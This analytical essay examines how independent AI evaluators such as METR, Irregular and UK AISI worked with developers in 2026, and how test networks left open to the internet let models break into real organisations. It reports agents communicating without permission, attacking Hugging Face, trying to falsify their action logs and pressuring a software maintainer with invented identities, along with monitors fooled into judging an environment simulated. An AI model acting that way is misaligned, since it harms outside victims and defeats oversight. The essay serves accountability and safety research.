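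In its second review, METR also found a miscount. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. Five had first answered differently, and METR wrote in its first review, in March, that all five had changed their answers after the follow-up. METR caught the error only because Anthropic later disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. A reviewer who works from the developer's documents can check the developer's reasoning much better than its facts.

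METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, so it wrote an updated review without this objection and published it alongside the original. The updated version contains no remaining objections to how Anthropic presented its evidence, and mentions the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix. METR again recommended the original, and promised another update if Anthropic's final text differed in important ways.

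METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests supported it and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed without this outside evidence.

METR publicly rejected Anthropic's case on a question where the company was asking for trust, though a sceptic could call this a safe disagreement because Opus 4.6 was already on sale and no decision depended on the review. METR's agreement is also less reassuring than it looks, because it drew on months of public use, which no reviewer has before a model's release. If Anthropic had made an equally strong argument for a new model, METR might have been unable to agree.

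### Four companies in one report

In both reviews, METR checked work the developer had done itself. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR did its own assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and their chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the companies used the models.

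METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge. It concluded that they plausibly did, but did not think they could have held out against strong security measures. METR also documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

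METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the text.

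This is harder to dismiss as safe criticism than the two reviews, because METR didn't end by endorsing a company's verdict. But the joint format made the criticism less embarrassing for each of the four companies, because the conclusion was about agents at "AI companies" rather than at one named company. The format may also have made participation easier, since no company had to volunteer alone.

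### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. METR called for independent investigations of such incidents, and on July 29 it agreed with OpenAI to conduct one.

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI paid no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

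The investigators were originally going to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and reasoned), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. With the extra visits, they ended up with about 1,300, chosen by a simpler and broader search, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

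They also checked whether the data were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

About 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, but about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Many agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. These findings reflect poorly on OpenAI, but OpenAI had itself disclosed the attack, and METR was adding details. The report is therefore weaker evidence of METR's independence than if it had exposed a hidden failure.

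The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI supplied one of them, which asked whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, and the answer partly favoured the company, because an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets were impossible to break in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

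METR had published its own proposal for such investigations just before the agreement, so readers can compare the two. The agreed scope left out the questions on which an unfavourable answer would have hurt OpenAI most. METR did not get to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

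METR's investigators could not run the main research model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They couldn't read most of the evidence either. The 1,300 transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, and even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but said it might not have noticed if Sol had.

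OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report. METR's private report had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It also edited the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but readers cannot see those edits.

In a footnote, METR explained that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and it admitted that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. This unusually frank admission confirms that a tester can feel pressure from a developer that doesn't pay it. METR's reason for restraint is respectable, because testers can't investigate without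 access, but a tester that had lost its independence could give the same reason.

### The public report and the private one

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team saw internal performance data on released and unreleased models, staffing and computing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests.

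Anthropic had also shared a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, so METR could compare it with what the company told the public. Publicly, Anthropic said AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

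Anthropic's public sentence was literally true, but only someone who had read both versions could challenge its wording, as METR did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This looks like the riskiest of METR's published disagreements with Anthropic, because it concerns a threshold the company had set for itself.

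Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep competitors from getting information that could speed up their work. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from the full evidence.

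### Who could change the text

METR's terms have varied a lot, even with the same developer. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, without pay. It used benchmark scores and questionnaire answers that Anthropic supplied, and ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording. A few weeks later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their review for METR as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

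| METR's publication | Developer's power over the text | How the developer used it, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Veto and redaction | METR reworded one minor point |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| OpenAI investigation, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Limited raw reasoning to 30 excerpts; removed some details |
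| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Review and editing | METR approved the final text but did not list the edits |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic did not use its veto on any of the three reviews. Even an unused veto can affect what reviewers write, because they know about it. For the March and May reviews, however, METR had the right to tell the public throughout that a review was under way. People would have noticed if Anthropic had then blocked publication, which gave it a reason not to use the veto. METR wrote in both reviews that it wanted to replace the veto with a right limited to redactions, and the terms stated in November give Anthropic only that right.

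The most heavily redacted reports came from the testers with the deepest access, since testers who see no confidential information have nothing to redact. A report without redactions is therefore not necessarily more independent. Readers can judge independence better by looking at what the tester saw and whether it could disclose the redactions.

### The investigation of Anthropic's own incidents

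METR has also agreed to investigate four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, 2026. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

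These are much better terms than METR had at OpenAI. METR can use transcripts from other periods to investigate whether the incidents were part of a pattern, which its agreement with OpenAI ruled out. The Anthropic agreement also had an effect before METR had reported anything, because Anthropic's staff discovered the records that led to the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* confirms that METR's investigation covers all four incidents. Preparing evidence for an outsider can make a company search more carefully, even if the outsider turns out to be lenient.

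METR's report does not appear to have been published yet. On December 5, METR's home page featured the OpenAI investigation and the November assessment, but nothing on Anthropic's incidents. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended on November 4, but the work may have started later or been extended, and a month's delay is not evidence of suppression. Anthropic has already published its own account, in which it withdrew its earlier description of the incidents as closer to operational failures and attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness in its models. Once METR's report is published, readers will be able to check whether it goes further than Anthropic's account.

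### Where are the commercial testers' disagreements?

Irregular, Gray Swan and Apollo do not appear to have published a review in which they reject part of a developer's argument for the safety of its model. They have published unflattering results, but that is different from publicly telling a client that its reasoning is wrong. Irregular warned that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, which did not contradict OpenAI's own rating of Astra's hacking ability as "Critical". Gray Swan ranked some developers' models very poorly. Apollo came closest to a disagreement when it declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

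Either deference to paying clients or confidentiality would explain this silence. Under terms like those in OpenAI's sample contract, a firm could object strongly in private and leave no public record. If contracts prevented firms from publishing any such objections, readers could not use silence to distinguish rigorous firms from captured ones.

Confidentiality alone need not prevent disagreement. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic, accepted a veto, and still published its objections. It secured the right to tell the public that a review was taking place and whether Anthropic had redacted it. A commercial firm could ask for the same right, but it may have less bargaining power because it needs the developer's money as well as its permission, and because a developer that wants a public review may prefer a charity with a reputation for independence.

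METR also does a different job from Irregular and Gray Swan. Anthropic asked METR to judge an argument claim by claim, and a reviewer of a long argument will nearly always find something to dispute. Developers mostly hire Irregular and Gray Swan to attack a system and report what happened. If Irregular reports that a model solved 86 of 226 challenges, the developer decides what that implies without asking Irregular whether it agrees. So METR's record of disagreements with developers would differ somewhat from theirs even if all three were equally independent.

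Outsiders can't tell how much of the rest is deference. A firm could help by publishing each year how many assessments it completed, in how many it disagreed with the client's interpretation, and how often a client refused to let it publish. A firm with only four or five large clients might worry that readers would guess which ones the numbers referred to. Pooling the totals over two years or across several firms would reduce that risk, but developers would still have to let their testers publish the number of refusals.

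## What did the 2026 testing accidents reveal about the testers?

Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the computer systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests that Irregular had built. The models were supposed to attack invented companies inside sealed practice networks, but the networks were connected to the internet. Accidents like these are useful evidence about a tester because they are unplanned and the tester can't select them, whereas Irregular chooses what to put on its website and its clients choose what to put in their system cards.

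### How the failure came to light

The earliest known case dates from January, when an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems. Other Claude models did the same from April onwards. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into one company's systems in early July. None of the public accounts suggests that Irregular noticed any of these intrusions at the time.

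On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, in an accident that did not involve Irregular. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching the records of its own hacking tests two days later for anything similar. It stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On July 27 it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

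Irregular then acted fairly quickly. It warned OpenAI on July 29 and told Google at about the same time. Anthropic made a public disclosure on July 30, followed by OpenAI on August 4 and Meta later that week. Irregular published its own account on August 14. On September 9 Anthropic disclosed the January case, which it had missed in its first search, and on September 18 Google confirmed that its model had been involved too.

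A client found Irregular's error, and looked for it only because of someone else's accident. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the company had corrected the error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of it, about six months after the January intrusion.

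### A slip or a misunderstanding?

The companies don't quite agree on why the tests were connected to the internet. OpenAI says both sides intended to isolate them, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic attributes the problem to both a misconfiguration and "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Irregular wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but argued in the same post that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, since real attackers use the internet. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the developers weren't fully aligned on procedures for tests that typically do have internet access.

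These explanations point to different faults. If an engineer at Irregular forgot to apply a setting, then Irregular failed to check its work. If Irregular thought some access was normal and its clients thought there was none, then nobody had written down something as basic as what access the test allowed, and both sides share the blame. Both faults probably contributed. Lahav said that staff had not configured the isolation controls and cited time pressure, which sounds like a slip, but the first lesson in Irregular's August post is to agree more clearly with the customer on each test's set-up.

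Irregular's engineers made the first mistake worse by inventing a company name for one scenario that matched a real website. Irregular says it normally checks for such overlaps, but the real site was obscure and the check missed it. In most runs the models stayed on the practice network, but in a few they went to the real site, apparently mistaking it for the target.

Sealing a test network is long-established, routine work. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called it a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matt Fredrikson, who runs Irregular's competitor Gray Swan, was more forgiving and suggested that testers who follow every best practice may still need new ones. His point fits the Hugging Face attack better than Irregular's accident, because OpenAI's models escaped their test by exploiting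 an unknown flaw, while Irregular's models got online without having to defeat any safeguards.

### One scenario or several?

Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts conflict on how many evaluation scenarios were involved. Irregular wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that its customers' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In one, a Claude model attacked the company whose name matched the one in the scenario. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one.

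The two accounts are consistent only if Irregular was describing the name clash alone. That scenario seems to have caused trouble for several developers, including OpenAI and Google. In its post, Irregular says it will focus mainly on that incident, and it barely discusses the others. The open connection was common to every case, so "the same underlying issue" fairly describes the cause, but it describes the events poorly because one mistake can lead to several separate incidents.

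The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collected security experts' objections to Irregular's post. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The post didn't include the dates of the incidents, how many there were, or any way to check whether the promised improvements had happened. Woodward also pointed out that the post offered three explanations for the name clash: human oversight, the obscurity of the site, and the possibility that new websites appear after a test is written. One of Irregular's remedies, rechecking names before every run, would help mainly if the site had appeared after the test was written, and Irregular doesn't say in the post that this was what happened.

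Some of the criticism goes too far. Woodward thought Irregular had contradicted itself by calling the disclosures one issue and then linking internet access to many incidents at several organisations. But the second remark seems to refer to all of the summer's accidents, including ones that didn't involve Irregular. The Record reported that Irregular's post didn't say whether the company had told the affected third parties, but the post says they "were notified". Readers can also check one of the post's claims by comparing the single scenario with Anthropic's three.

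The lack of a total matters because only Irregular could provide one. Outsiders can't work it out by adding up the victims in each disclosure, because models from different developers attacked the site with the matching name, and the same company might be counted several times.

In early August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the flaw had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It had also affected Google, which had known since the end of July but felt that the intrusions did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Irregular may well have had a duty to keep Google's name confidential, so its refusal to answer is defensible.

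The August 14 post is harder to defend. Irregular wrote that it had timed the report to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google made its first public comment five weeks later. Irregular may have meant only the customers that planned to comment, and further down it uses the more careful phrase "some of the relevant parties". But most readers would have taken the opening to mean that every relevant customer had already commented. Leaving out the word "all" would have avoided this and still kept Google's secret. Because Irregular sells accurate accounts of what happened in tests, the wording counts against its candour more than the missing total does.

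### Finding six runs in 141,006

Irregular says in its defence that the intrusions were very hard to spot, because they happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's account supports the second point, since its affected runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The logs of a hacking test also consist largely of attacks, so software that looks for suspicious behaviour will flag nearly everything in them. A reviewer then has to tell attacks on real companies from attacks on invented ones.

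How well this defence works depends on how many of the records a reviewer reads. Anthropic's three incidents involved six bad runs. If a reviewer reads a randomly chosen share *f* of the records, the chance of missing any particular bad run is 1 − *f*, and the chance of missing all six is (1 − *f*)⁶. The last column of the table gives the chance of finding at least one run from each incident. This is much lower than the chance of finding at least one of the six, because two of the incidents had only one run each and the third had four.

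| Share of records read | Number of records | Chance of finding at least one bad run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,100 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 97.5% | 137,500 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A reviewer who spent half an hour on each record would need about 14 working years to read 55,000 of them. The reviewer would also have to recognise a bad run on seeing it. Anthropic later found that some of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even when given the record, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic counts this among its more worrying findings.

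The 141,006 runs included some that weren't Irregular's, because Anthropic was searching every hacking test in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Someone who checked only Irregular's runs would have had fewer records to read, though the same share of them, for the same chance of finding a bad run. If Irregular's tests made up a tenth of the total, reading 5,500 records would have given a 95% chance, and the rate of bad runs would have been about 1 in 2,350. Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 could hold for Anthropic's tests alone only if more than 60,000 of the runs were Irregular's. The figure probably covers all its clients, so outsiders can't check it.

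A firm that runs thousands of simulations in two or three days should expect rare events to happen. Suppose a model attacks a real organisation in 1 run out of 20,000, and the tester makes 5,000 runs for each evaluation. The chance of at least one such attack is then 22% during one evaluation and 92% over ten.

As Irregular says, reading a sample of records would probably have missed the attacks, because they were rare. But the open internet connection was presumably there in every run of the affected tests, including those in which the model behaved perfectly. A program that tried to load a public web page from inside the practice network would have found the connection within seconds, before any model had started. Network records would also have shown it, since a sealed environment should have almost no traffic to the outside, however many attacks are going on inside. Anthropic's second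 search took roughly this approach, first checking 481 million records for signs of internet access and then having Claude read the 9.2 million that remained.

Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that monitoring of this kind was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". His criticism is fair about the network but seems a little harsh about the logs, because nobody has a good tool for sorting permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

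### The developers' share of the blame

Anthropic also failed to notice that its models had broken into real companies, though it had months of records of them doing so. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards. In April it had begun a company-wide security drive, which at one stage moved about 150 product engineers onto security and related work. The drive overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

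Anthropic also wrote part of the tests. In its prompts, it told Claude that there was no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, although according to Irregular, the instructions in the name-clash scenario did include the target's internal addresses. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards used in its public models, as is normal in such tests. It later calculated that the filters on one of those models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents.

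These admissions weaken one of the better arguments for trusting Irregular, that its expert clients would notice shoddy testing. Four developers with some of the best security staff in the industry used a faulty environment, and nobody noticed the fault for months. Clients evidently examine a tester's challenges and scores much more closely than its network. "Trusted by the world's leading AI labs" is therefore weaker evidence about a firm's operations than about its hacking expertise.

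The models were also at fault, and Irregular's judgement of them looks poor. Irregular wrote that the name-clash incident revealed nothing "particularly notable" about any model's behaviour, because the website was so easy to break into. Anthropic took a similar view at first, but by September it considered its models' behaviour in the incidents worse than anything in its earlier system cards. All four runs of Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, and none stopped for that reason. This wasn't quite Irregular's subject, since it specialises in what models can do rather than what they tend to do, but a client reading its post would not have learned that the models' behaviour was a concern.

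### How other testers reported their own failures

The UK AI Security Institute also had an accident the same week Anthropic was searching its own records. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute published its findings on August 4.

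UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives the numbers that Irregular's post lacks. The institute ran one exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without the testers' approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

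UK AISI's failure was different from Irregular's. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but it had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a longer technical report lists this omission among five possible contributing factors. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going outside the permitted area. UK AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

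UK AISI's quick detection is weaker evidence of its care than the dates suggest. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of its runs at the institute, far more often than in Irregular's tests, and its use of Tor was conspicuous. General security software raised the alarm, and nobody was watching the exercise itself. UK AISI also took longer to warn a developer. It told OpenAI on August 3, six days after the discovery, while Irregular had taken two days.

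At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed attacks by people on METR. In March 2026, somebody stole a key to publicly available models and used it for three weeks, running up about $600,000 worth of usage. A researcher had put an AI-written program on a personal server, and a flaw in the program had switched off its login. METR was slow to notice partly because the developer had given it the credits for free, so there was no bill or spending limit.

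In May, while hackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a database that held some confidential records about models. An independent researcher found and reported the hole, and METR paid a reward. METR believes the attackers never got in. It had already earned a SOC 2 Type I certificate, but that covers the design of an organisation's security controls on a given date and doesn't guarantee good practice from day to day. METR also said that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, the issue raised by Irregular's case.

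| | Who noticed | Longest time unnoticed | From discovery to public account | Number of incidents disclosed | Outside help or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Anthropic | About seven months | 18 days | None given | None announced |
| Anthropic | Its own staff | About seven months | 6 days for the first three | Three, later four | METR |
| UK AISI | Its own security team | Three days | 7 days | 19 actions in 10 runs | METR, scope not settled in August |
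| METR | Its own staff; an outside researcher | About three weeks | About five months for the first | Two | A security consultancy |

METR's delay is the longest in the table. METR also shared its post with several AI companies before publishing it and made minor changes to the wording at their request. Admitting a mistake was easier for UK AISI and METR than for Irregular, because a government body and a charity don't lose sales by doing so, and neither was keeping a secret for a paying client. That explains some of the gap in candour, but not why Irregular left out its own total, which wouldn't have identified anyone.

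Irregular says it is expanding its reviews of what models do in tests and creating an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It has not announced an outside investigation of its part in the incidents. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the four Claude cases, so METR's report may describe Irregular's environments, but METR will not be working for Irregular or the other three developers.

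### New conditions for testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, and resumed them with new conditions. By the end of August it had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices:

- The test runs in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and somebody verifies this before every evaluation.
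- The model first tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, so that the tester can fix any holes.
- The tester confirms that each challenge has a solution. A model that can't reach its target tends to look for another one.
- The prompt says what the model may and may not attack. It gives instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than making claims that may turn out to be false.
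- A monitor that knows these limits watches the run, alerts a human and ends the exercise if the model crosses them.

The list fits the failures well. The first item would have caught Irregular's open connection, and the third addresses the faulty prompts at UK AISI. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, as it should, given its own part in the incidents. The conditions also don't depend on finding a rare event among many records, which is progress.

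Restricting internet access makes tests less realistic. Irregular argues that a test without it can understate what a real attacker could do with the model, and UK AISI wants to keep some access under tighter control. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off access entirely until it had a new way of containing models. Under Anthropic's rules, an outside tester that needs the internet must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong. This is sensible for safety, but it gives the developer more influence over how outsiders test its model. A developer that disliked a realistic test could object to it on security grounds.

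The published list also doesn't cover what happens after an accident. It sets no deadline for telling the public or the other developers that use the same environment. Notification of both groups was a weakness in the summer's events.

OpenAI promised on August 4 to review its approach to outside testing, including requests for internet access, monitoring, and how testers should report incidents. It has since published principles for third-party assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) links to them approvingly when discussing the placement of evaluators inside AI companies, but it isn't clear whether they came out of the promised review.

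Irregular promised a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely. Its spokesperson mentioned the paper in early August, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper still had no publication date on November 3 and does not appear to have come out since. Three or four months is not long for a document that several rival companies may want to comment on. But Irregular left many of the open questions for this paper, including its standards for internet access, and has kept testing models such as GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Irregular reported that the environments for those tests were sealed, but nobody outside the firm has publicly confirmed this.

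### Four developers with one supplier

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the summer's news was mostly about one faulty environment at one supplier, though it looked like four companies losing control of their models. Constantin is right about the open connection. Constantin also says that a model that attacks aggressively in what it believes is an exercise is behaving as the exercise requires. Anthropic had publicly abandoned much the same view of its own models ten days earlier.

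The summer's other accidents need other explanations. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* points out that Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face attack or in a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by Frontier Security, an American firm. In that test, Kimi had access to GitHub, a site that hosts software, in case it needed to install programs. It hacked nobody, but it found the benchmark's answers there and copied them, which made its score worthless.

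That case also raises the question of whether Irregular's tests measured models accurately. If models had internet access that the designers hadn't planned for, some may have looked up help or wasted time on the wrong target. In their first accounts, Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI don't discuss whether this changed any published scores. A handful of runs with intrusions among thousands would barely change an average score, but the connection was open in many more runs than those.

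When developers share a testing firm, accidents can be less frequent but affect more developers at once. Suppose that any testing firm has a 10% chance of a serious containment failure in a given year. If four developers each use a different firm, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer has an accident is 34%. If all four share one firm, that chance falls to 10%, but the chance that all four are affected at once rises from 0.01% to 10%. They would then have no unaffected tester to turn to while they sort out the problem.

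Sharing a supplier does have some advantages. Irregular could warn OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and one repair protected every client. Using four firms might also have helped less than the calculation implies, because testers share habits. UK AISI described open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in the field.

The same dependence is more worrying for the test results. An intrusion leaves a victim and a record, so somebody may eventually notice it. If Irregular's challenges consistently missed some dangerous ability, several developers would report reassuring scores in their system cards, and readers might take the agreement as confirmation. Someone would have to test at least one of the models with challenges from another source to notice the error.

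Irregular's position between competitors also slowed public disclosure. It knew by the end of July which developers the flaw had affected, but it let each of them decide when to speak, and the full list took seven more weeks to come out. Standard contract terms could settle this in advance, for example by letting a tester publish the number of affected clients and outside victims, without names, within 30 days. The current terms are not public, and ComplexDiscovery notes that outsiders don't know how the contracts divide responsibility for the damage, or whether Irregular, its clients or the companies that the models broke into will pay for it.
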